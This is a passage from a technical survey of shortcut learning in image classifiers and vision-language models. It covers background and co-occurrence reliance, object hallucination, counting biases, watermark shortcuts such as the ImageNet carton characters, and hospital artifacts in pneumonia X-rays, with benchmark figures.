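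Agarwal and colleagues made COVAR, a test that controls these factors separately. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an AI image editor to put each object into 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. They then changed the object's size, viewpoint or position, which gave 396,000 images. New backgrounds lowered CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy by an average of 23.8 points. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others, so the average can be very misleading about a particular class. COVAR has no equivalent of the same-class control, and some of the 23.8-point drop must come from the editing itself.

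COVAR's most useful result is that shrinking the object raised the share of errors that were background-driven among 18 CLIP-type models, about doubling it in most of them. The share reached 50.7% for one model that splits images into large patches, compared with 30.5% for a similar model with smaller patches. Changing the viewpoint also greatly lowered accuracy but hardly affected this share.

### Accuracy as the object and scene grow less related

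Most tests compare a matching background with a mismatched one. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) instead measured what happens as the mismatch increases. Their test, ImageNet-OOC1k, contains 1,137 backgrounds and 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 classes. They used an AI tool to remove the original object from each background and checked each result by eye.

The researchers used the last layer of a classifier to measure how related two classes are. This layer holds a list of numbers for each class, and multiplying the list by an image's features gives the class's score. Classes with similar lists tend to score high on the same images. The distance between two classes is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists, averaged over ten networks after the distances are put on a common scale. On this scale, "hen" is close to other birds and "holster" is close to weapons. A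 background takes the class of the object it originally contained.

Bersch and colleagues pasted objects at every distance onto 260 of the backgrounds, making 953,862 images, and tested 35 models. Accuracy fell in all of them, including CLIP, by 9 to 19 points between the most and least related pairs of object and background, with an average drop of 14.5 points. Every image in the comparison has a pasted object, so pasting alone can't explain the trend. Adjusting for the object's size and position and for the difficulty of each background and cut-out reduced the drop to 9.9 points. Also adjusting for visible seams around the object made almost no further difference.

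The most likely explanation is that a background raises the scores of the object usually found there and of similar classes. When the models classified backgrounds with no object, about 25% of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the missing object, compared with the 3% expected by chance. A bird's background therefore helps a model recognize another bird placed on it, but not a television.

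The result depends on how relatedness is measured. Accuracy also fell for models that weren't used to define the scale, and on scales built from three independently trained networks. But on scales based on the similarity of the class names or their position in WordNet, average accuracy first fell and then rose again. "Less related" here means less alike to a classifier, and nobody has yet checked whether people would judge relatedness the same way.

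The effect also varied between backgrounds. For 184 of the 260, accuracy tended to fall as the object became less related to the background. For the other 76 it tended to rise, strongly for 25 of them. A test with only a few backgrounds could therefore give very different results depending on which were chosen. The backgrounds that hindered recognition of unrelated objects were mostly natural scenes, while those that helped were more often places such as rooms and roads. Bersch and colleagues hypothesize that natural scenes may create stronger expectations about what belongs in them.

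### An object found in the patches and lost in the answer

Bersch and colleagues also looked for the point at which a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, goes wrong. The model has an extra summary position that collects information from all the image patches, and it uses this summary to classify the image. The researchers applied the model's final classification step to every patch at each layer to see which class each patch supported.

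In some errors, many patches supported the correct object, and the summary moved towards the correct class until the second-to-last layer, then away from it in the last layer. The correct class was among the top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. Most of the decline in accuracy came from other errors, in which few patches supported the object at all.

To recover the lost objects, the researchers replaced the first answer with the second when their scores were close, the patches supporting the second answer were more tightly clustered, and the two classes were not too similar. This recovered 4,277 lost objects, made 456 correct answers wrong and raised overall accuracy by 5.7 points. The researchers chose the settings on the same 75,000 images, so the gain on new images might be smaller. The same settings also improved accuracy in four other vision transformers, including one with no summary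 position.

The recovery shows that the patches contain usable information about the object, but not that the background causes the last layer to lose that information. The researchers did not change the network's internal activity to see whether its answer changed.

### How people use the scene

People also recognize objects less accurately when the scene doesn't fit. In *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021) tested VGG-16 on images from two earlier studies of people, such as a hatchet in a forest and the same hatchet in a supermarket. In unfitting scenes, people's accuracy had dropped by 14 points in one study and 13 in the other, while VGG-16's dropped by 27. The exact ratio means little because there were only 40 pairs of scenes and VGG-16 is an old network, but the direction agrees with other evidence that networks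 depend on the scene more than people do.

*The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (Kul and Wills, 2026) tested people and models on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual places and positions. Both people and models named objects more accurately when the objects were isolated than when the whole scene was visible. Isolating an object also makes it clear which of several things to name, so this improvement need not mean that the scene was misleading.

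If a model is more accurate on objects in fitting scenes than in unfitting ones, the fitting scenes could be helping, the unfitting scenes could be hurting, or both. *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation* separates these effects by adding a plain white background. A fitting scene helps if accuracy is higher in it than on white, and an unfitting scene hurts if accuracy is lower.

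### When using the background is an error

Using the background is reasonable when the object is hard to see and the link between object and scene will hold wherever the model is used. A dark, blurred shape in a camera trap image is more likely to be an animal that often visits that spot, so a model that ignored the location would make more mistakes there. If biologists move the camera, the same rule becomes a shortcut because the link between animal and location may no longer hold.

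Two other errors occur when the scene overrides a clearly visible object and when the model reports an object that is not there. The second error is easy to overlook because most test sets have an object in every image. A network that labels an empty branch "bird" will do well on such a test, but it would be useless for sorting the many empty frames that camera traps produce. Testers can check for this error by including backgrounds with no object and allowing the answer "none".

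The choice of backgrounds should depend on how the model will be used. Random backgrounds are good for finding out whether a model depends on the scene at all, but they produce combinations that few users will photograph, such as a fish in a concert hall. Polar bears do occasionally appear on grass, and a model for wildlife surveys has to recognise them there. For such a model, the most informative figures are its accuracy for each animal on each background surveyors expect, with the animal at the sizes it will have in their images.

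## Reliance on objects that usually appear together

A companion object is one that usually appears alongside the labelled object, such as the person standing on a pair of skis. A tester can remove or insert it separately from the rest of the background. It is often a label too, so a model that lists everything in a picture can miss an object that appears without its usual companion, or report a companion that is absent. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, give the example of a model that misses a microwave outdoors, or reports a refrigerator in a kitchen that has only a microwave.

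Each error has its own test:

- Erase the companion and check whether the model still recognises the target. As a control, erase a different object of similar size.
- Show the companion without the target and check whether the model reports the target. As a control, show a similar scene with neither.

Testers should run both tests in each direction, because a model may need a person to recognise skis but not skis to recognise a person. A model can also combine a companion object with other cues, as in UrbanCars, a dataset where both the background and a nearby object predict the type of car.

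### Skis without a skier

Singh and colleagues studied COCO-Stuff, a set of everyday photographs with 171 possible labels, several of which can apply to one photograph. To find the labels that depended most on a companion, they trained an ordinary classifier and calculated a ratio for each pair:

dependence = average probability of the target with the companion / average probability without it

If "skis" gets an average probability of 0.8 when a person is present and 0.2 otherwise, the ratio is 4. The researchers excluded objects that rarely occur with the target and kept the 20 pairs with the highest ratios.

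Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a classifier ranks the photographs containing an object above the others. The standard classifier scored 66.2 on objects shown with the things they usually appear with, and 24.5 on objects shown without them.

The missing companion objects may not explain all of this gap, because average precision also falls when an object is rare. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), who repeated the study in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, counted 984 test photographs of skis with a person, 9 of skis alone and 39,511 without skis. Suppose a classifier finds all the skis but also reports skis in 40 of the photographs without them. Those 40 errors count against both groups, so 96% of its reports are right for skis with a person (984 of 1,024) but only 18% for skis alone (9 of 49), even though it recognises both equally well. Skis are an extreme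 case, but the two scores are hard to compare whenever the groups differ greatly in size.

Comparisons between training methods are safer, since every method is tested on the same photographs. Singh and colleagues' main remedy, feature splitting, changes how a ResNet-50 learns from the 2,048 numbers it computes just before its final layer. When a training photograph shows a target without its companion, the network learns from it through only half of these numbers, and the program fills the other half with recent averages. These rare photographs also get extra weight. For all other photographs, the network learns through both halves as usual, so it can still use the companion when it is there.

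| Training | Alone, original | With companion, original | Alone, replication | With companion, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.5 | 66.2 | 23.9 | 65.0 |
| Photographs with both objects deleted | 28.4 | 28.7 | 29.0 | 59.6 |
| Tenfold weight on targets alone | 30.4 | 60.8 | 28.5 | 60.0 |
| Feature splitting | 28.8 | 66.0 | 28.1 | 64.8 |

Feature splitting gained about four points on lone targets and lost almost nothing when the companion was present. The simpler methods did about as well on lone targets but lost at least five points when the companion was present. Kim and colleagues also found that their method needs both the splitting and the extra weight. On lone targets, splitting alone scored 23.6 and the extra weight alone scored 24.0.

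Feature splitting also helped on UnRel, a set of photographs of unusual combinations such as a dog riding a bike. It raised the score from 42.0 to 52.1 in the original study and from 43.0 to 49.9 in the replication, though only three labels could be tested. The replication found no benefit on a set of animal attributes.

### Objects pasted into a scene

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) added out-of-place objects to images. They pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and ran an object detector on the result. Depending on the elephant's position, the detector missed it or called it a chair, and sometimes it no longer found a cup or a book elsewhere in the room.

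The researchers then moved pasted objects across 29 photographs. By a fairly loose standard, the detector's results for other objects changed in 20.6% of positions. Much of this happened because the pasted object covered one of them. When it covered none, the figure was 4.5%.

Some of the errors seem to come from reliance on objects that usually appear together. For example, a detector labelled a cow's foot near a television as a "remote". But pasting an object into an image also leaves sharp edges, which may cause errors. Detectors also discard lower-scoring boxes that overlap higher-scoring ones, so a change in one place can lead to changes further away. Pasting in a plain patch of the same size would have helped to separate these causes.

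### Naming objects that are not there

Generative vision-language models learn from pictures and text in which the same objects often appear together. If forks and plates nearly always appear with a table in the training data, a model shown them may be likely to answer "dining table" even when no table is visible. Researchers call this error object hallucination.

One way to test for this reliance is to ask a model yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a dining table in the image?", about objects that are present and objects that are not. Accuracy alone is a poor summary because it counts invented and missed objects together. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results for three small open models on POPE, a common test of this kind. One of them, LLaVA-1.6-7B, answered 67.2% of the questions correctly. It recognised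 only 54.5% of the objects that were present and, by calculation from the reported figures, wrongly said yes to about 20% of those that were absent. More than two thirds of its errors were missed objects. The false-yes rates for Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, calculated the same way, were 23% and 19%.

These figures come from a version of POPE that picks the absent objects at random. The same study tested the model on absent objects in pictures that still contained the things usually found with them. The unmodified model reported the object in 61% of pictures where the researchers had masked it out, 65% of those where software had filled the gap, and 56% of those that contained only the associated cues. The masked pictures are the weakest evidence because the hole keeps the object's outline. The 56% is more telling and is far above the roughly 20% for randomly chosen objects, although the two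 tests differ in more than whether the associated objects are present.

The hallucination rate depends heavily on how a test's pictures are chosen. On Causal-HalBench, which compares answers on original and counterfactual images, the three models hallucinated the counterfactual object 7% to 13% of the time. When they described photographs freely, 32% to 41% of their captions named at least one absent object.

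### Training a model to forget a pairing

The unlearning study's remedy, called PURGE, trains a model further on two sets of pictures with yes-or-no questions about an object. In the version that did best on most tests, the "retain" set shows the object without its usual cues, and the "forget" set shows the cues without the object. Training raises the probability of "yes" on the first set and lowers it on the second, using this penalty:

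penalty = (2/β) × log(1 + (p / p₀)^β)

Here p is the probability the model now gives to "yes", p₀ is the probability the original model gave, and β is a setting, 0.1 in these experiments. Training pushes p down less strongly as p falls further below p₀, which makes it more stable than pushing at a constant strength. Each run used about 16,000 examples and adjusted only a small part of the model.

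The next table gives results before and after training. The four groups used for worst-group accuracy differ in whether the object and its usual cue are present.

| Model | Captions naming an absent object | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 41.2% → 11.3% | 32.0% → 60.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.4% → 9.6% | 46.3% → 62.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.2% → 20.7% | 47.5% → 59.2% |

On the pictures without the object, this version lowered the error rate from 56–65% to 20–23%. LLaVA's recognition of objects that were present also rose, from 54.5% to 96.2% on POPE, so its improvement did not come simply from answering "no" more often. In a separate comparison on 4,000 POPE questions, 940 of its answers changed from wrong to right and only 12 from right to wrong.

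The size of the improvement is less certain. The paper reports the retrained LLaVA's accuracy on MM-SpuBench, another shortcut test, as 71.9% in one place and 78.3% in another. PURGE's training questions also have the same yes-or-no form as POPE's, so practice with the format may account for some of the gain on POPE, though it can't explain the better captions.

### Finding shortcuts from a model's errors

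A test built from a list of known pairs can find only the shortcuts that someone thought to include. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from errors instead:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images, taken from existing benchmarks, and collected the 11,225 it got wrong.
2. They had GPT-4o look for errors that a spurious correlation could explain. It proposed 1,717, and human reviewers accepted 194.
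3. For each of these, an image generator made ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it. The right answer stayed the same. For a question about the weather, for instance, one set could show a person with an umbrella in sunshine and the other only the sunshine.
4. They kept a question if at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points lower on the pictures with the cue. This left 124 questions, each with its own correlation.

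About a third of the 124 cases involve objects that usually appear together. For example, a model reports that a person with ski poles is skiing when the person is walking. In slightly more cases, the model answers based on an eye-catching object instead of the one in question.

The fourth step tests the cue directly, but with only ten pictures per set. A model with a true accuracy of 50% on both sets would show a drop of at least 30 points by chance about 13% of the time, and each question could pass with any of three models. Some of the 124 correlations may therefore not be real.

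Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, the newest from early 2025. The models answered 15% to 38% of the 124 original questions correctly, compared with 41% for guessing and 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. The researchers chose questions with a wrong answer that had already misled GPT-4o, so scores below chance are not surprising. The models scored 23% to 51% on the generated pictures with the cue, which are a fairer test. Warning GPT-4o about misleading features raised its accuracy on the original questions from 16% to 42%.

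The researchers also trained models on some of the correlations and tested them on others. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were:

| Further training | Original questions, unseen correlations | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original misleading questions | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated misleading pictures | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated misleading pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

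Training on some correlations clearly helped with new ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned a general skill of looking past the dominant cue, but it may have learned only to avoid the most obvious answer. That would help on every misleading question but hurt on ordinary ones, where the obvious answer is usually right. The 14-point drop on ordinary questions fits this explanation. Testing the retrained model on the matching pictures without the cue would help show which explanation is correct.

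### Animals with an extra leg

The parts of an object also usually appear together. A dog's head and body, for example, nearly always come with four legs. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made pictures of 91 animals with an extra leg and asked five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the legs. The models made no errors on a sample of unaltered pictures, but they averaged 2.1% accuracy on the altered ones.

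Across seven kinds of picture, including altered logos, flags and chessboards, the models averaged 17.1% accuracy and gave the expected but wrong answer 75.7% of the time. Removing the background raised accuracy to 38.1%. A probe could read the leg count from the models' image-processing parts with 95% accuracy, which shows that those parts had encoded the presence of an extra leg.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader test on 16 newer models, using an image generator to make 554 pairs of pictures that differ in one count, such as a car with four wheels and the same car with six. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Each question offered four answers, one of which was always the normal count. The models chose that answer in 77% of their errors on altered pictures, compared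 with about a third expected if they had simply miscounted.

The models gave the normal count for 64% to 67% of pictures with a part removed, but for only 22% to 36% of those with a part added. Reporting a fourth leg on a three-legged animal is much the same error as reporting a table that is not there, so a test that only adds parts will underestimate the problem.

Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy slightly, by 4.3 points, which suggests that recognising the animal or object prompts the usual answer. Warning the models that some images had been altered raised it by the same amount. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the name alone does not cause the error.

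The best scores on altered pictures were 64.6% for Gemma-4-31B and 62.1% for Qwen3.8-27B, both open models. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, scored 47.5% despite having the highest accuracy on normal pictures. These scores are much higher than the 2025 score of 2.1%, but many of the changes, such as a giraffe with five heads, are also easier to notice than one extra leg.

The main CounterCount results are for models with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Turning it on in four open models raised their average accuracy by only 3.8 points. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, so it cannot show whether the strongest models of late 2026 still make this error. GPT-6 Astra's results on DecoyCount suggest that some counting questions are still hard for it, but that benchmark doesn't measure how much a familiar count influences a model's answer.

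## Finding watermarks and overlaid text that predict the label

Shops, agencies and websites print names, copyright notices and addresses over their photographs. If one source supplies many of the pictures in a class, its mark predicts the label. People tend to look past such marks, so developers can review a dataset without noticing the problem.

### The horse pictures with a copyright tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a standard set of 9,963 photographs for comparing image classifiers. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a small tag naming their source. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers trained on the set. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small patches across an image. The other was a deep network pretrained on other photographs and then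 fine-tuned on PASCAL. Both recognised horses well in the ordinary test.

The researchers made attribution maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's score for a class among the units of the layer below, according to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share, and the shares add up to the score. The largest shares were on the horse and rider for the deep network, but on the tag in the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier.

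Editing the pictures confirmed this. Removing the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score but left the deep network's almost unchanged. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

Reading thousands of maps one by one is impractical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program that compares the maps for a class and groups those that highlight similar areas. The horse maps fell into four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and similar riding equipment. The other two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

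The deep network instead recognised some aeroplanes by the padding around their images. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. In aeroplane photographs this padding was mostly plain blue, because the edges tend to show sky. The researchers found this fault with the grouping program, having missed it when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's answers. A model that ignores one known mark may therefore still use others.

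### From an attribution map to a test

A search for unknown marks has five steps.

1. Compute an attribution map for each training image of a class.
2. Group similar maps. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, also rank the classes by how cleanly their maps separate into groups, so that a person can start with the most suspicious of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.
3. Look at the images in each unusual group and form a hypothesis, such as "text in the corner means horse".
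4. Add the suspected mark to clean images, including images of other classes. Add a control mark of similar size and contrast to copies of the same images.
5. Compare how much each mark raises the score of the suspected class, and how many answers move to that class.

Adding a mark is usually easier than removing one, because an opaque mark replaces the original pixels. Anders and colleagues used the method on photographs of skin lesions and on ImageNet.

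The last two steps are necessary because a map shows where the influential pixels are, but not what about them mattered or whether the model's answer would change without them. Maps can also fail to highlight a mark that the model relies on. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* reports experiments in which three kinds of explanation method only sometimes revealed a model's reliance on a spurious cue, even when the researchers used them to look for that cue.

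Grouping works badly when a mark changes position. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, applied grouping to handwritten digits placed in the four corners of an image, and the groups mostly reflected the corner instead of the digit. A watermark whose position varies might be split among several small groups that are easy to overlook.

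### Cartons with Chinese watermarks

Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have Chinese characters across the centre, giving the names of carton factories or their contact people. None of the 50 carton pictures in the validation set, which usually serves as the test set, has such a mark. Li and colleagues found that ResNet-50 classified only 48% of those 50 pictures correctly, compared with 76% over all classes. The low score hinted that the model relied on the characters, whereas the ordinary test in PASCAL had hidden this kind of problem.

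*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that grouping attribution maps had already exposed VGG-16's reliance on watermarks in carton pictures. These pictures also often have a web address or date in the bottom right corner, but networks are less likely to learn from those because the usual preprocessing crops off the edges.

To test other models, Li and colleagues built ImageNet-W. They printed half-transparent white characters across the middle of every validation image, almost from one side to the other. The text is the Chinese word for "shortcut", three times over. They used two main measures:

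overall change = accuracy with the mark − accuracy without it, over all classes

carton gain = accuracy on cartons with the mark − accuracy on cartons without it

ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell by 26.7 percentage points, from 76.1% to 49.4%, while the average fall across models was 10.7 points. The average carton gain was, coincidentally, also 26.7 points. The carton gain is better evidence of a shortcut than the fall in overall accuracy. Li and colleagues also tested other texts on ResNet-50, which serve as control marks.

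| Text added | Overall change (points) | Carton gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Shortcut" three times, Chinese | −26.6 | +40 |
| "One two three four five six", Chinese | −6.1 | +22 |
| "Shortcut" twice, Korean | −12.3 | +34 |
| "Shortcut", Japanese | −2.7 | +18 |
| "Shortcut", English | −6.4 | +8 |
| The letters a to l | −5.5 | +4 |
| "Shortcut", Arabic | −7.8 | +4 |

The English word and the Chinese numbers lowered overall accuracy by about the same amount, but the numbers raised carton accuracy almost three times as much. Li and colleagues conclude that the presence of a watermark matters, not its content. But its appearance clearly matters a great deal, and dense characters like those in the training pictures had the largest effect. The researchers chose the text for ImageNet-W partly for its large effect, so the 26.7-point loss is closer to a worst case than to what a typical watermark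 would do.

Not all of the new errors seem to be predictions of "carton". ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points over all images, but its accuracy fell by 26.7 points. Some of the other errors probably occurred because the text covered the object, and some may involve other classes that the network had linked to Chinese text.

In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) searched 20 ImageNet networks for classes whose scores respond to overlaid text. They added random strings of seven characters to 998 photographs and measured how reliably each class's score distinguished the marked copies from the originals. Chinese characters affected class scores more consistently than Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits did. The affected classes included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", and in GoogLeNet up to 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to Chinese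 characters. The classes most sensitive to the other scripts included "web site" and "book jacket", for which text is a reasonable cue. The measure detects small but consistent changes in a score, so a network won't necessarily mislabel many images as a sensitive class.

The fault can also spread to new models, because developers often reuse an ImageNet network and train only a new final layer. Bykov and colleagues did this with DenseNet-161 for 256 object classes, and some of the new class scores responded to Chinese characters. Leaving out the 0.5% of internal features most sensitive to the characters greatly reduced the response. The researchers could leave out up to 10% of the features without a significant loss of accuracy.

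### Larger models and models trained on web images

Larger models lost much less accuracy on ImageNet-W, but many still used the watermark to recognise cartons.

| Model | Training data | Overall change (points) | Carton gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | −26.7 | +40 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | −8.7 | +34 |
| ViT-L/16, larger | ImageNet | −6.2 | +34 |
| MAE ViT-H/14, larger still | ImageNet | −3.5 | +30 |
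| SWAG ViT-H/14, new final layer only | 3.6 billion Instagram images, then ImageNet | −4.9 | +8 |
| SWAG ViT-H/14, all layers adjusted | The same | −3.1 | +18 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's web images | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | −4.9 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | −3.6 | +16 |

Among the transformers trained only on ImageNet, the overall loss shrank from 8.7 points to 3.5, while the carton gain hardly changed. The larger models were better at recognising objects behind the text, but the text still pushed them towards predicting a carton almost as much. Pre-training on other images reduced the carton gain more than increasing model size did. The shortcut seems to come from ImageNet itself, because in the two SWAG rows, adjusting every layer on ImageNet produced a larger gain than training only a new final layer. That 10-point difference amounts to only five of the 50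 carton pictures, but Li and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in two smaller versions of SWAG.

The CLIP models were not trained on ImageNet's labels, yet their carton accuracy also rose. A likely reason is that watermarked pictures from carton sellers are common on the web. Li and colleagues found such pictures in LAION, the public collection used to train two of these models. The evidence for this explanation is weaker for the model trained on OpenAI's own collection. On carton pictures, the watermark raised that model's average probability for "carton" by only 1.8 points, compared with 13.8 for the same-sized model trained on LAION-400M.

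All the models in the table date from 2022 or earlier, and later studies have used different marks. *MiMu* (2025) adds copyright words and web addresses to test images. *SwordBench* (2026) tests CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, but it gives each of ten classes its own text watermark during training. It can therefore show which models readily learn a link between a watermark and a class, but not which ones already have the carton shortcut. *SwordBench* suggests that DINOv2 does not learn to attend to text hints because it was trained on images without captions. None of these results show whether GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 has the carton shortcut.

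### A search across all of ImageNet

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched every ImageNet class for cues that can trigger a label without the object. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose final layer scores each class by adding up weighted internal features. For each class, they split the variation in these weighted features into components, which often correspond to particular kinds of picture. For example, one component for "hummingbird" was strongest in photographs with a bird feeder. Feeders were clearly visible in 15% of the class's training images.

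A program then started from a plain grey image and changed it to strengthen one component as much as possible. If the result showed a feeder but no bird, and the network still confidently classified it as a hummingbird, the component was suspicious. A researcher checked ten components per class, along with matching photographs and attribution maps, which took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person reviewed the findings, 322 spurious features remained, in 230 classes. They include graffiti for freight cars, eucalyptus for koalas and a printed label for hard discs. Most of the examples Neuhaus and colleagues show are objects or backgrounds, so the search is useful for more than finding watermarks.

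To confirm the shortcuts, the researchers looked for real photographs that had the cue but not the object. Several networks classified a bee on a feeder as a hummingbird. As with the CounterAnimal photographs, something other than the cue could also have contributed to the error.

The resulting test, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. Its score is the chance that a model gives a higher probability for the class to a real example than to a picture with only the cue. A perfect score is 1. The researchers also used the components for a repair called SpuFix, which needs no retraining:

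repaired class score = original class score − positive contributions of its spurious components

For other networks, SpuFix finds the internal directions that vary most closely with these components and limits their contributions in the same way.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Spurious ImageNet score |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 57.4% → 56.8% | 0.630 → 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet | 84.8% → 84.8% | 0.803 → 0.819 |
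| VOLO-D5, trained on ImageNet | 87.1% → 87.1% | 0.882 → 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 87.0% → 87.0% | 0.910 → 0.913 |
| EVA-G/14 CLIP | 89.8% → 89.8% | 0.919 → 0.925 |

SpuFix barely lowers accuracy, but it helps little in networks other than the one in which the researchers found the components. Training ConvNeXt-L first on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more classes, helped far more than SpuFix did. Some of the spurious cues, including bird feeders, are separate classes in that collection. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored low before SpuFix partly because the researchers used that network to find candidate photographs for the test.

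Anders and colleagues proposed a similar repair for a known mark. They find the direction in a network's internal activity that best separates marked images from clean ones, then set every image's value along that direction to the average for clean images. This works well only if the direction carries no useful information about the object. Alternatively, they continue training the network with the mark added to images from other classes, so that the mark no longer predicts one label.

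### How common a mark must be

A tag on a fifth of the horse pictures was enough to mislead the Fisher vector classifier but not the deep network. Hinns and Martens (2025) studied the effect of frequency directly in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*. They trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras and put text in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures. The text clearly influenced the attribution maps once it appeared in 15% of the zebra pictures, or 7.5% of all training pictures. Accuracy hardly differed between test sets with and without the text until the share passed 25%. The difference then grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points, when the network was using only the text.

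The test design may explain why accuracy was slow to reveal the shortcut. A network that used only the mark scored 100% on the marked test set, so the zebras must have had marks and the horses must not. The mark could therefore only help with zebras, most of which the network already recognised. Marking the horses and counting how many the network then classified as zebras might have exposed the shortcut at a lower share.

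In a 2024 study, Hinns and Martens added watermarks to 10% of the horse pictures. The classifier was about 95% accurate, and its answer changed in 24.5% of cases when a program erased a detected watermark and filled the gap. But blurring rocks changed the answer almost as often (21.7%), so it is hard to say how much the watermark mattered. Filling an equally small area without a watermark would have been a better comparison.

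Far fewer marked images can have a measurable effect. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) used three datasets, each with 50,000 or 60,000 small images, and added fixed patterns to a few training images of one class. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often the model's predicted probability for that class rose by more than 10 percentage points. With a noise pattern spread over the whole image, one to three marked training images were enough to raise this count significantly. Small patterns in one part of the image generally had less effect.

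The patterns somewhat lowered accuracy even in networks trained on no marked images, so those networks are the baseline. Accuracy on marked test images of other classes began to drop further at around 10 to 100 marked training images, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

The researchers found a similar effect with natural cues. They removed a setting, such as autumn scenery, from all the training photographs, then put back ten photographs of one class in that setting. In five of nine trials, this significantly changed how often the network gave that class's label to other objects in the same setting.

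These thresholds differ so much partly because the studies measured different things. A few marked images can shift a model's predicted probabilities without changing many of its answers. The noise pattern was also identical each time and covered the whole picture, whereas the text on the zebras varied in wording and position. There is no share of marked images below which a mark is safe to ignore, and a rare mark is worth testing if it appears almost only in one class. In Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri's experiments, adding noise to the training images or penalising large weights reduced the effect but did not remove it completely.

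## Traces of equipment, treatment and file processing in images

Scanners, cameras, medical treatments and image-saving software leave traces in images, known as acquisition artifacts. Many of these are invisible to people, unlike a watermark, which anyone can see if they know to look for it. Most of the evidence comes from medical imaging, where a shortcut can make a model miss a serious illness.

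### How a trace comes to predict a label

A trace can become more common in one class than in the others for several reasons:

- Sicker patients go to particular hospitals or have their scans on particular machines. A patient too ill to leave the ward, for example, has an X-ray from a portable machine.
- Doctors have already treated the patient, so the image shows a tube, an implant or ink on the skin.
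- Developers take each class from a different collection, and different software has resized and saved the two collections.

Drains, ink and the metal letters that mark a patient's left or right side are easy to see, but differences in noise, contrast, sharpness or compression may not be. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* that networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't identify the features that make this possible. Looking through the images is therefore not enough to rule out a shortcut.

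### Hospital identity in pneumonia X-rays

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The researchers trained a convolutional network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and kept those from Indiana University's hospital network as an outside test. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays, 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's.

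The study measures performance by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

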